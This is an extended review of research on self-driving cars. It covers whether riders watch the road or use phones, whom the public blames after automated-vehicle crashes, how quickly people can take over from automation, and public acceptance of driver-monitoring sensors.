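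People who trust a self-driving car more do seem to watch the road less in practice. Souche and Laroche describe a simulator experiment, published by Walker and colleagues in 2019, in which participants who reported more trust looked at the road less and paid more attention to another task. The experiment compared what people said about the car with where they looked, which a questionnaire cannot do. Trust may not have caused all of the difference, since some people may be both more trusting and more easily drawn to a screen.

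Using an automated vehicle, even a simulated one, can in turn increase trust, according to 2018 research by Molnar and colleagues that Souche and Laroche cite. A nervous rider may watch the road on the first trip, see nothing go wrong, and have a phone out by the tenth. People who have never used such a car may therefore predict their behavior on a first ride fairly well, but not their behavior after many rides.

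Souche and Laroche found no connection in their data between the activity people chose and their willingness to use an autonomous vehicle at the price of an ordinary car. They suggest this is because so many respondents said they would watch the road. Their estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a connection, since the data are compatible with a difference of 10 percentage points in either direction. But the result does not support the idea that people who would watch the road mostly reject the technology.

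Respondents who did not associate automated driving with stress were about 11 points more willing to use a self-driving car than those who did. The difference was 9 points after Souche and Laroche adjusted for age, income and other characteristics.

Souche and Laroche appear to have reversed one of their conclusions. They say that being able to work in the car makes people less willing to use it, perhaps because people fear a heavier workload. But they coded willingness as 1 for yes and 2 for no, so a negative coefficient means greater willingness. Their conclusions about stress and pleasure are correct only if the coefficients are read this way. On that coding, the coefficient of −0.109 for people who could work in the car means they were about 11 points more willing to use it. The paper also describes respondents aged 46 to 65 as more favourable, but their coefficient of 0.097 suggests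 they were less favourable.

### Who is willing to use these cars

Willingness to use a Level 3 car varies far more between countries than the wording of one question could explain. In *Profiling the Enthusiastic, Neutral, and Sceptical Users of Conditionally Automated Cars*, Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues (2022) sorted L3Pilot's respondents by whether they intended to use such a car and planned to buy one. Across the 17 countries, 42% were enthusiasts, 42% were neutral and 16% were sceptics. Enthusiasts made up 84% of the sample in India, 76% in Turkey and 74% in Indonesia, but 23% in Sweden, 18% in Germany and 13% in Finland.

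Enthusiasts tended to be younger and were slightly more often men. They knew more about what the cars can do and expected more productive travel time, comfort and safety. Because people who look forward to using the time are more likely to want the car, the first buyers may be more willing to use a phone than the average driver in these surveys.

In Germany, 46% of respondents intended to use a Level 3 car, but only 17% planned to buy one once it was available. They may have been waiting for lower prices, or thinking of a rental car or someone else's. BMW later dropped its Level 3 system for lack of demand, which fits the 17% figure better.

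These surveys all record older opinions. In 2014 hardly anyone had been able to ride in a driverless car, and when L3Pilot began its survey in 2019, no manufacturer was selling a Level 3 car. The national American poll and the Texan poll of 2026 described earlier still found plenty of caution, but neither shows how many people would ride in a driverless car or what they would do during the ride.

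In the British survey from March 2025, 31% thought that the person in a self-driving car must pay full attention. In 2014, 44% of Britons said they would watch the road. The difference doesn't show that people had relaxed, because respondents were describing their own plans in 2014 and what they thought was necessary in 2025. Many people may believe that watching is unnecessary and intend to do it anyway.

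### What people did in the trials

L3Pilot also put people in cars and simulators, so it could compare the questionnaire with behaviour. In a presentation of the results, L3Pilot (2021) reported engagement in non-driving activities for four groups. It was 82% and 98% in the two groups of ordinary drivers on motorways. One of these groups used a simulator, and the other rode at test sites or in "Wizard of Oz" cars, in which a human secretly drives so that the car seems to drive itself. Engagement was 56% in the urban trials and 41% among professional drivers on motorways.

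Ordinary drivers in the motorway trials turned to other activities about twice as often as answers to the European questionnaire would suggest. Part of the gap comes from the measures, since someone who looks at a phone once has engaged in another activity but might not agree in a questionnaire that they "would use the time" for such things. People who volunteer to test an automated car are also probably keener on it than most drivers, and they may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. Even so, the gap is large and in the direction that research on trust would predict.

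The professional drivers were much more restrained, perhaps because they were used to supervising cars at work or knew more about how the systems fail. The urban figure also makes sense, because people have more to worry about and look at on a city street than on a motorway.

Some participants turned to other activities without agreeing that the system had acted appropriately in all situations. Agreement ranged from 31% to 80% depending on the group, but at least 41% of every group turned to other activities, so the group with the lowest agreement must have included some of these people. They may have thought the car's mistakes were minor, or counted on a takeover request to warn them of anything serious.

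Nearly half of the American Super Cruise and Autopilot users described in the previous section texted at least sometimes with the system on, which is further evidence that people look away more than the intention surveys suggest. These users had chosen to buy their cars and had time to get used to them, whereas most survey respondents were imagining a first ride. A government that relied on people's stated plans to watch the road would probably overestimate how many still do so after a few months of uneventful trips.

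## Whom people blame when a car drives itself and crashes

Someone can think that a rider may text in a self-driving car and still feel, after the car hits a pedestrian, that the rider should have looked up. Researchers who ask only what should be allowed will miss the second opinion. Asking about blame as well can reveal that people expect riders to watch the road, even if they didn't mention it when they said texting was acceptable.

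Blame for a crash is an unreliable sign that people think someone should have been watching the road. They may hold a person responsible for a crash because that person owned the car, chose to use it or can afford to pay. Similarly, a dog owner can accept responsibility for a bite without having neglected the dog. A death also makes people judge ordinary conduct more harshly.

A fairer test compares two people in identical cars that have identical crashes, one watching the road and the other using a phone. The outcome is the same for both, so

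evidence of an expected duty to watch = blame for the phone user − blame for the person who was watching.

If people blame a phone user about as much as someone who wasn't using a phone, they are blaming the phone user for something other than the phone. Few experiments make this comparison, and most instead vary who was driving and who could have stepped in.

### Who drove and who could override

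*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) uses short stories about a man called Hank in a car on a two-lane mountain road. The car has a main driver and a second driver who can override the first. Hank or the software can fill either role.

In the missed intervention scenario, a pedestrian is walking in the car's lane and the brakes fail. The other lane is empty, but the main driver stays on course. The second driver could swerve but doesn't, and the car kills the pedestrian. In the harmful intervention scenario, the pedestrian is in the other lane. The main driver rightly stays on course, but the second driver overrides the main driver and steers into the pedestrian.

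The researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In May 2017, 779 people judged the two shared cars, an ordinary car driven by Hank, and a fully automated car that Hank could not override. In the ordinary and fully automated cars, the only driver, Hank or the car, makes the fatal mistake. Participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy Hank was and how much he had caused the death, then did the same for the car or its manufacturer. The blame and causation ratings did not differ significantly, so Awad and colleagues combined them.

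| Car | Missed intervention: human | Missed intervention: car or maker | Harmful intervention: human | Harmful intervention: car or maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drives an ordinary car | 75.7 | 36.3 | 84.5 | 17.6 |
| Human drives, software can override | 72.8 | 48.5 | 24.0 | 78.2 |
| Software drives, human can override | 70.2 | 59.5 | 83.1 | 22.1 |
| Software drives, human cannot override | 32.6 | 75.6 | 29.6 | 80.6 |

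After a harmful intervention, people blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, whether that was Hank or the software. After a missed intervention in a shared car, both had made a mistake, but people blamed Hank more than the software. When the software was driving, the gap was about 11 points, and about 16 points in a separate sample of 786 people in September 2017. Participants rated Hank and the software as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the gap.

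The gap arises mostly because people blame a machine less when a human supervises it. The software scored 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when Hank could have corrected it. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would excuse manufacturers for the same reason, and that manufacturers would then have too little incentive to improve their cars. They suggest that national safety rules may have to make up for this.

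They saw a similar pattern after the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. Neither the car nor the driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. Much of the press coverage focused on the driver, and a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though no evidence supported it.

The most useful comparison for the question of phones is between the versions of Hank. People blamed him almost as much when he only had an override as when he drove an ordinary car (70.2 against 75.7). When he had no override, blame fell to 32.6, so the power to step in added about 38 points.

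This still does not show that people expected Hank to watch the road. In the story, he "decided to not override", which implies that he knew about the danger. Anyone who sees that a pedestrian is about to die and can prevent it has a strong reason to act, even if they had no duty to be watching the road. Awad and colleagues did not vary phone use or inattention, and Hank is not looking at a screen in any of their stories.

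Hank scored 32.6 even when he was only a passenger. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may think a passenger accepts some responsibility by getting in. Part of the score probably reflects how people use such scales, because even the maker of an ordinary car got 17.6 when Hank himself steered into the pedestrian. The published margin of error for the passenger's average score implies a standard deviation of roughly 32 points, so many participants must have blamed him hardly at all while others blamed him heavily.

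The difference in blame between human and machine depended on there being a clear mistake. A third study, with 973 participants, replaced the empty lane with a dilemma in which the car would kill either one person or five. In that study, Hank and the software received similar blame in the shared cars, and a passenger without an override received a blame score of only 19. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press material on the version of the research published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, gives a total of almost 5,000 respondents and the same main result, that people blamed human drivers more than the cars.

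People may blame machines more than humans when the two don't share the driving. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared autonomous and human-driven vehicles in otherwise identical accidents. Participants blamed the autonomous vehicle more in five of six scenarios, but the result was sharply reversed in the sixth. The leniency toward machines that Awad and colleagues found therefore probably depends on having a human to blame.

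### When the driver was not watching

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, came much closer to comparing someone who was watching with someone who wasn't. They recruited 250 licensed drivers through Prolific, another online platform, and dropped 12 who failed attention checks. The rest had a median age of 25.

Each participant read one story about Robyn, who was supervising a partially automated car. The car drives well for a long time, meets a situation it does not know, and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so and the car crashes. Only Robyn's behaviour beforehand changes:

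- Robyn pays full attention to the car and the road.
- Robyn spends a few seconds looking for a podcast on the car's entertainment system.
- Robyn's mind wanders for a few seconds to what to have for dinner.
- Robyn spends a few minutes reading news articles on the entertainment system.
- Robyn daydreams about holiday plans.

Participants then rated on a 100-point scale how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were. They held a distracted Robyn about 10 points more responsible than an attentive one. This is the best available measure of how much failing to watch adds to blame, but the 99% interval runs from 0.3 to 21.5 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or quite large.

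The other differences were much bigger, with the manufacturer scoring about 56 points below Robyn and the car about 65 points below. Robyn's distraction did not measurably change how participants divided responsibility among the three. Most of Robyn's blame cannot have been for looking away, because participants put most of the responsibility on the driver even when the driver had been watching the whole time, as supervision demands, and was too slow.

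Participants also did not clearly distinguish between reading the news and daydreaming, although a driver chooses to read and does not choose to daydream. If they had been punishing a deliberate breach of duty, they should have judged the driver who read the news more harshly. The length of the distraction made no clear difference either, but this comparison may be faulty. The published summary says that the holiday daydream, intended as a long distraction, left Robyn inattentive "for a few seconds", the same as the short distractions.

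Participants rated a distracted Robyn about 31 points less aware of the situation, and they thought a less aware driver was less able to take control. But lower ability did not reduce the blame. Beckers and colleagues had expected blame to fall with ability, and they call the mismatch a "culpability gap".

This experiment varied inattention but not phone use, since Robyn used the car's own screen. People might be harsher about a hand-held phone, which they associate with an offence. The car also needed supervision, so the result is little evidence of how people would judge someone who is entitled to look away.

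*Attention all ‘drivers’* is one of the few experiments that vary phone use directly. It randomly assigned 205 people to read about a manual, partially automated, highly automated or fully automated vehicle that hits a pedestrian while the driver is using a phone, sleeping, working or driving under the influence. The driver's behaviour made no significant difference to participants' judgements. According to the rest of the paper's title, drivers could be to blame "no matter your behaviour or the level of vehicle automation".

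All four drivers were doing something that would be wrong in an ordinary car, so the similar judgements show only that people did not clearly rank phone use above or below the other three behaviours. People may still blame a driver for using a phone, but testing that would require a comparison with a driver who was watching the road. With about 50 people for each level of automation, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences, such as people tolerating phones in the fully automated car but not in the partially automated one.

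### Passengers with no controls

If people blame even someone who cannot steer, brake or override the car, at least part of that blame must come from something other than a duty to supervise.

*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants in total. The experiments compared the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a robotaxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi with a human driver. None of the three controlled the vehicle, and in every case it injured a pedestrian in the same way. Participants held the owner and the robotaxi passenger more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi.

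This held in both China and South Korea, whether participants took the occupant's point of view or an outsider's, and whether or not the occupant was in the car at the time. When the occupant was somewhere else, participants cannot have been blaming that person for looking at a phone instead of the road. Zhai and colleagues do not list what the occupant was doing during the ride among the things they varied.

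Participants expected people in driverless cars to foresee what using such a car might lead to, but did not think they had more control over the driving than taxi passengers. This fits the idea that people blame riders for deciding to use the car, a decision made before it matters where they are looking.

Participants may also blame the occupant of a driverless car because the occupant is the only human they can picture, whereas a conventional taxi has a driver to blame. Or they may blame the occupant first and then be more inclined to say that the occupant should have foreseen the crash. The experiments show that foresight and blame are linked, but it is harder to establish which judgment people make first.

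An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Human and machine drivers* (2023), found that people in China and South Korea held the human less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the human had less control. The pattern was the same whether the pedestrian was injured or killed, and whether participants rated each party's responsibility or divided it between them. When the human and the software in a conditionally automated car jointly caused a crash, participants wanted the driver and the manufacturer to share responsibility.

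The two studies are compatible. Occupants have less control as cars take over more of the driving, which can explain why people blame them less. People also expect occupants to show foresight, which can explain why occupants still get more blame than taxi passengers.

### Liability in seven countries

Surveys of the public have mostly asked about liability or what should happen after a collision. The largest set of answers comes from BRAVE, an EU-funded project on public acceptance of conditionally automated cars. In *Report on the findings of the BRAVE population survey*, Schrauth, Maier and colleagues (2020) analysed 6,608 responses from France, Germany, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Australia and the United States. The responses came from online panels between December 2019 and February 2020, with quotas for sex, age and region.

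The survey asked who should be liable if such a car causes a crash while driving itself. Respondents could choose only one answer.

| Respondents | Person behind the wheel | Car manufacturer | Car owner | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | 45.4% | 36.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Sweden | 57.0% | 29.1% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| United States | 44.5% | 33.2% | 18.7% | 3.5% |
| Slovenia | 38.6% | 41.8% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

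Respondents in every country except Slovenia most often chose the person behind the wheel, even though they were told that the car had caused the crash while driving itself. Women and older people were more likely to choose that person. People who mainly travelled by motorcycle or moped leaned towards the manufacturer, and a quarter of them chose the owner. Of the 190 respondents who gave another answer, about a quarter wanted to decide each case on its facts.

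These answers fit readiness to take over at least as well as supervision. Schrauth and colleagues mention failure to take control in time as one possible reason to hold the person behind the wheel liable. The question did not specify whether the car had issued a takeover request, and it did not mention a phone, so a respondent who held the person liable could have imagined somebody sleeping, texting, or watching the road but reacting too late.

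Many respondents probably thought this person had a demanding job. In the same survey, 87.7% wanted drivers of conditionally automated cars to receive special training.

### Whether the occupants may leave

For the British edition of the *Driverless Futures?* survey, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) asked 4,860 people online at the end of 2021 for their views as citizens rather than as possible buyers. One group judged statements about what should happen after a collision involving a self-driving vehicle. Of that group, 72% disagreed that the occupants "were not driving and so should be free to leave the scene".

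Tennant and colleagues' American edition of *Driverless Futures?* (2022) had 1,890 respondents at the start of 2022, and 485 of them answered the questions on collisions. Again, 72% rejected the idea that the occupants could leave.

The nearly three-quarters of respondents who wanted the occupants to stay did not necessarily hold them responsible. Some may have wanted the occupants to help the injured, describe what happened or give the other party the owner's details. Just before answering, British respondents read that the *Highway Code* requires anyone involved in a collision to stop and exchange details, and American respondents read a similar reminder about drivers' handbooks. Some people may have just applied the rule they had read. Tennant and colleagues say it would take more research, with different scenarios, to find out what responsibilities people have in mind.

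Other answers suggest that respondents were at least as suspicious of the car as of the passengers. In Britain, 82% wanted the car off the road until a full investigation was complete, and 69% would let a regulator ban every vehicle of the same type in the meantime, compared with 72% and 56% in the United States. At least nine in ten respondents in each country wanted investigators to have all the vehicle's data.

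British respondents also wanted a human who could step in. Among drivers, 81% would want to be able to take over if they felt they could handle the situation more safely, and 79% of non-drivers would want somebody in the vehicle who could take control. But 69% worried that riders would not react quickly enough if the car prompted them to take over. None of these statements mentions watching the road, and someone who wants to be able to take over may plan to do so only when the car prompts them.

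### Why the results differ

The experiments and surveys used different questions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how much of the blame falls on the human. Being liable may mean only having to pay, whereas being blameworthy means having done something wrong. A person who stays at the scene may also have done nothing wrong.

The answer format also affects the results. In the experiments of Awad and colleagues, participants rated each party separately, so they could blame both heavily. When Hank failed to override, he scored 70.2 and the car or its maker scored 59.5. If participants could have chosen only one party, as in the BRAVE survey, many who blamed both would have counted as blaming Hank alone. The 45.4% in the BRAVE survey who chose the person behind the wheel may also have thought the manufacturer was nearly as much at fault.

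The person's control over the car also differed between studies. Robyn was supervising, Hank could override the car in some stories but not in others, and the person in the BRAVE question had to be ready to take over. The people in the experiments by Zhai and colleagues could not intervene. The term "self-driving vehicle" in the *Driverless Futures?* surveys was less specific about the person's role, and the Ipsos answers on legal responsibility showed that people fill such gaps in very different ways.

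None of the three surveys varied what the occupant was doing, so they cannot show whether people would treat a texting passenger differently from a watchful one. In all of this research, only *Attention all ‘drivers’* may have measured that difference for a fully automated car, and it compared phone use only with other lapses.

### A person to absorb the blame

Many researchers think that the public blames the human too readily. In a 2019 paper that Zhai and colleagues cite, M. C. Elish called this problem "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company that made it.

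Beckers and colleagues set out the case that some responsibility should move from the driver of a partially automated car to the manufacturer when automation has weakened the driver's ability to respond. On this view, people deserve blame only to the extent that they were able to prevent what happened. Supervising a machine for a long time reduces that ability, because attention drifts during monotonous work and a person who has lost track of the traffic needs time to catch up. Even highly trained pilots struggle to monitor an autopilot for long periods. Drivers may not notice that their attention has drifted, which makes it hard to correct. The manufacturer designed a task that people do badly, yet its terms of use make the driver responsible for it.

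When asked to explain their ratings, participants often said that the driver should have supervised the car, had read or should have read the manual, and had chosen to buy or drive it. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held the driver less responsible. Beckers and colleagues had not told participants about the research on attention, and they leave open whether that information would have changed anyone's mind. Experience with such cars might change people's minds, since 201 of the 250 people recruited had never or only rarely driven one.

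### The reply from choice

The law and most people blame drunk drivers even if they were unable to brake in time, because they chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, someone who switches on driver assistance and picks up a phone has caused their own inability to respond. They could also have stopped using the system, or pulled over to write a message.

The reply is strong against a person who texts in a Level 2 car. It is weaker against one whose mind wanders despite an honest effort to watch, because that person did not choose to stop paying attention. They did choose to use the system, but the manufacturer sold it as something an ordinary driver could supervise. Anyone who relies on this reply should therefore blame the driver who reads the news more than the one who daydreams. The participants in the experiment did not clearly do so, which suggests that they were not applying the reply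 consistently.

A Level 3 system is designed to let the person look away, so texting is no longer a failure to supervise. But missing a takeover request because of a text is still a failure to be ready. British law similarly holds the user-in-charge responsible for using a phone but not for the driving.

A robotaxi passenger can be blamed for little except deciding to get in. A taxi passenger makes the same decision, knowing that human drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. If a robotaxi is at least as safe as a taxi, choosing it puts pedestrians in no greater danger, and the passenger has foreseen nothing that should have stopped them. This changes if the passenger ignored a warning that the car was faulty. An owner has additional duties, such as maintaining the brakes and installing updates, but these come before the trip and don't require anyone to watch the road.

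A rider who has a stop button can be said to have had a chance to prevent the crash. In the experiments by Awad and colleagues, an override raised the human's score by about 38 points. If people react to a stop button in the same way, a company that adds one to reassure passengers could also expose them to much more blame, even when nobody could have pressed it in time.

A person's choice can also justify making them pay without implying that they did anything wrong. A legislature could require owners of driverless cars to insure the people those cars might injure, on the ground that those who benefit from a risk should cover its cost. In the BRAVE survey, 61% chose either the person behind the wheel or the owner, and some of them may have meant only that this person should pay.

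## Whether a watching passenger could prevent a crash

Blaming someone for not stepping in makes sense only if stepping in could have worked. That depends on how much time they had, whether they were looking at the road, and how much control they had over the car. A person with a wheel and pedals who watches the road can prevent some crashes that a person absorbed in a phone cannot. A robotaxi passenger without controls has far fewer chances to prevent a crash, and none of the experiments below tested whether watching helps in such a car.

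### Notice, understand, decide, act

Suppose a load has fallen off a lorry and the car isn't slowing down. The person inside must notice it, understand that it is in their lane, decide what to do, and do it. After a few minutes without driving, a person can fail at any of these steps.

People fail to notice a hazard because they are looking at something else or their minds have wandered. Someone who has just looked up takes longer to understand the situation because they don't know what is behind or beside the car. *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis (Pandey, 2021), cites research suggesting that people need 7 to 12 seconds to grasp the situation after the car asks them to take over, and up to 20 seconds to judge the speeds of surrounding vehicles.

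Automation also makes it harder to decide whether to intervene. An ordinary driver only has to judge the road, but a passenger watching a self-driving car also has to judge whether the car has detected the object. Waiting to find out leaves less time to act, but acting immediately may interfere with a car that was about to brake.

Acting is the quickest step. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time people need to get physically ready to drive hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is a reflex. A hand on the wheel is therefore a poor sign that someone knows what is happening.

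For this reason, the review measures takeover time up to the first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of people take much longer than the rest, so a car that allows only the average time will not give them enough time to take over.

### Two seconds or ten

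The simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) used a speed of 100 km/h, which is also the daytime limit on Dutch motorways. At that speed, a car travels 27.8 metres a second, so it covers 83 metres during a 3-second response and 278 metres during a 10-second response.

Now compare a stationary object that appears 2 seconds ahead with one for which the car issues a takeover request 10 seconds ahead. Assume that the car keeps its speed until the person brakes, and that firm braking then takes off 7 metres per second every second. Stopping from 100 km/h needs

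27.8² ÷ (2 × 7) = 55 metres.

| Warning | Person responds after | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds (56 m) | 1 second | 28 m | Hits the object at about 70 km/h |
| 2 seconds (56 m) | 3 seconds | None | Hits the object at 100 km/h |
| 10 seconds (278 m) | 3 seconds | About 195 m | Stops with about 140 m to spare |
| 10 seconds (278 m) | 9 seconds | 28 m | Hits the object at about 70 km/h |

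With two seconds' warning, even an alert person cannot stop the car in time, though they might steer round the object. Braking after one second would still remove about half of the car's energy before impact, which could save a life. Someone who has to look up from a phone first would probably do nothing before the crash.

With 10 seconds' warning, a phone user has time to stop the car if they respond within 8 seconds, but not if they first finish a message that takes 10 seconds.

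The car can warn the passenger only about a hazard it has detected. It may also brake for that hazard by itself, and a working system will usually do so sooner than a human. Watching is therefore most useful when the car has missed a hazard, but the passenger will get no warning then. Driver assistance systems depend on a human to catch such mistakes, but Level 3 and Level 4 systems are not supposed to.

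Warning people much earlier doesn't solve everything. Liang and colleagues report that researchers recommend fixed warning times of 5 to 15 seconds, and that people may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm.

### When drivers step in on real roads

The best evidence that watching helps comes from Level 2 cars. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver assistance in ordinary traffic. They reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers, and in 43% of them the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those cases, a vehicle visible on the video was missing from the system's recorded data, or appeared there late or inconsistently. The drivers could see a vehicle that the system had apparently not registered properly, although the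 recordings don't show which component was at fault.

Stepping in did not end the danger at once. Danger is usually measured by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, time to collision reached a lower point in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Most drivers who braked or steered had begun before the system switched off, but brakes need time to work. Among takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. A car at 100 km/h would travel another 33 metres in that time.

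Nobody can tell from these recordings how many crashes the drivers prevented, because some of the cars might have braked in time. The drivers also had pedals, a steering wheel and a duty to supervise.

### Watching with nothing else to do

In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator built around a real Peugeot. Participants had no phone or other secondary task. They drove on country roads and a motorway, handing control to the car and taking it back when a tablet on the dashboard prompted them.

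The share of time they spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving. An earlier experiment cited in the paper found that this share fell from 75% in manual driving to 41% in automated driving, but its participants had other things to do. The two experiments also differ in other ways, but together they suggest that people look away largely because they have something else to look at.

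The takeover request itself drew people's eyes from the road. During takeovers, participants spent about a third less of their time looking through the windscreen than during automated driving, and more than five times as much looking at the tablet. (The paper's text and its table disagree about the speedometer, which according to the table received about three times as much attention in manual driving.)

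These people kept their eyes on the road, but the experiment does not show that they would have caught a mistake. The simulated car handled roadworks and traffic jams by itself and prompted them to take over. An eye tracker also can't measure whether people take in what they look at.

### Finishing the text first

*Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (Ch, Fortier and colleagues, 2024) tested texting directly, again in a Level 3 simulator. Each of its two experiments had 24 participants, mostly young students, who texted on a hand-held phone, answering questions in the first experiment and playing a guessing game in the second. Meanwhile, the car followed another at about 105 km/h on a straight, otherwise empty highway. After a minute, the car asked them to take over within either 10 or 30 seconds.

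Most people in the first experiment stopped texting once and then drove. A few went back and forth between the phone and the road, which happened 3% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 11% of the time when they had 30.

| Average time after the request | Stopped texting once | Went back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: first look at the road | 7.3 s | 1.4 s |
| Questions: took over | 8.0 s | 11.9 s |
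| Guessing game: first look at the road | 10.2 s | 3.4 s |
| Guessing game: took over | 11.8 s | 13.3 s |

These averages combine the 10-second and 30-second conditions, so they are not the times to expect from someone given only 10 seconds. On average, people who answered questions and stopped texting once took control less than a second after they first looked at the road. They met the deadline but had almost no time to study the traffic before they started driving.

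In the simulator, lane keeping and speed control were similar however people switched between the guessing game and driving, but the road was straight and had only one other car, so there was little to misunderstand. People who were well into the game tended to finish it before driving, which is risky because they cannot always tell how long finishing will take.

Responses in a real car were much faster. *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues, 2021) describes a closed-track test that imitated Level 3 automation, using a car with driver assistance and a supervisor in the passenger seat who could take control. At 50 km/h, the 14 participants took over in 0.76 seconds on average when they had no other task, and in 1.35 seconds when they were typing on a phone, by which time the car had travelled about 8 metres further.

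That difference probably understates how much texting would hinder people in traffic. The request always came after 30 seconds, so participants could learn to expect it. They also had no hazard to understand and only had to put their hands on the wheel or press a pedal.

### A buzz on the arm

A car could also alert people to what lies ahead without making them watch the road. Pandey tested this in a simulated Level 4 car with 134 students playing Fruit Ninja, a fruit-slicing game, on a phone. Half of them wore an armband that vibrated 25 seconds before one of five events: an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road or a closed road. They had learned beforehand which vibration pattern signalled each event.

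Students with the armband identified 4.3 of the five events on average, compared with 3.3 for students without it. Those with the armband looked up 36 times during the drive, while those without it looked up 134 times. The two groups played the game about equally well.

The armband vibrated to signal which event was coming, and the screen went blank before the event appeared, so the students' correct answers show that they could recognise the vibrations. They did not have to take over, because the steering wheel and pedals were not connected. An armband also cannot warn of a hazard that the car has not detected.

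The students without armbands are more informative about watching. They looked up about eight times a minute during 16 minutes of driving but still failed to identify about a third of the events. At 100 km/h, a car would travel about 200 metres in the roughly seven seconds between such glances, so if an object appeared 2 seconds ahead, the car would often reach it before the passenger looked up again.

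### What a rider without controls can do

A robotaxi passenger who notices a danger may be able to press a stop button, speak to the operator or phone for help. These actions can help when the danger develops over minutes. A rider might smell smoke, see floodwater blocking the road, or realise another passenger is ill. Someone using a phone can notice most of these between messages, and will need the phone to call the emergency services.

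A stop button is less useful when a pedestrian steps out. If a passenger takes 3 seconds to respond, a car going 40 km/h in a city travels 33 metres in that time. If the button makes the car look for a safe place to pull over, the car will stop too late. A button that makes the car brake hard at once might occasionally prevent a crash, but a nervous passenger could also use it to stop the car in front of a lorry.

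Whether riders should watch for such moments depends on how the crashes they prevent compare with the ones they cause:

crashes prevented on balance = *M* × *c* − *F* × *h*,

where *M* is the number of trips on which the car misses a serious danger, *c* is the share of those on which a watching rider prevents the crash, *F* is the number of trips on which riders stop the car needlessly, and *h* is the chance that a needless stop causes a crash.

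In an invented example, a car misses 4 serious dangers in a million trips (*M*), and riders prevent a crash in a quarter of those cases (*c*), so they prevent one crash. If riders also stop the car needlessly 2,000 times (*F*), and one in 1,000 of those stops causes a crash (*h*), they cause two. As cars improve, they miss fewer dangers, but the number of needless stops need not fall, because riders may be startled just as often by safe manoeuvres. A gentler stop is less likely to cause a crash, but it is also less likely to prevent one.

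Boredom reduces *c* further. Long periods of passive monitoring cause fatigue, according to Liang and colleagues, and fatigue can turn into drowsiness. Even people whose job is to watch can fail at it. Cai and colleagues cite the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona as an example of what happens when the human on board stops paying attention. A paying passenger has less reason to concentrate than a safety operator.

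Requiring riders to watch could also give everyone else a false sense of security. A company might release a car sooner if it counted riders as a safeguard. Judging by the experiments on blame, the public might then excuse the car for mistakes that a rider had almost no chance of correcting.

### What sensors can check

If a car needs a human, the manufacturer can monitor that person with a steering wheel sensor that detects hands and a camera that tracks the head and eyes. If the person looks away for too long, the car warns them, usually with a light or a sound, and some systems eventually slow the car down or switch off. In a Level 2 car, the camera should check that the driver is watching the road, while at Level 3 it only needs to check that the person is awake, in the seat and able to respond.

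Eye-tracking cameras and steering-wheel sensors each miss some kinds of distraction. On the test track, Morales-Alvarez and colleagues also had participants feel for screws in a bag of chocolate balls. Participants could do this while looking at the road, and they looked at it far more than when typing on a phone. Yet at 50 km/h they took 1.38 seconds to take over, about as long as when typing. A camera that tracked only their eyes would have rated them as attentive. A wheel sensor would have detected that their hands were off the wheel, but it cannot detect whether a driver who is holding the wheel is also reading a message.

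Cameras cannot detect whether someone has understood the traffic, because a driver who is daydreaming may still look straight ahead. Cameras also work less well in poor light or when something blocks their view of the face. Heart-rate monitors might reveal more about a person's mental state, but movement disturbs their readings.

### Whether people accept the sensors

Open Roboethics Institute's *Internal Sensors* (2018) surveyed 1,374 people across the United States about sensors in "semi-autonomous" (Level 3) cars. Respondents ticked every sensor they would be comfortable having in such a car, and did the same for a car they drove themselves.

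| Sensor | Semi-autonomous car | Manually driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Touch sensor for hands on the wheel | 62% | 59% |
| Camera that checks attention to the road | 45% | 42% |
| Sensor that measures alcohol | 49% | 49% |
| Camera that detects alcohol or drug use | 33% | 31% |
| None of these | 17% | 20% |

Respondents preferred touch sensors to cameras. Automation made little difference to their comfort, but it made more difference to whether they thought sensors should be mandatory: 64% said yes for semi-autonomous cars and 49% for manually driven ones. At least 238 people supported a requirement for semi-autonomous cars without ticking the attention camera. They may have had a touch sensor in mind, or wanted other drivers to accept a camera that they would dislike themselves.

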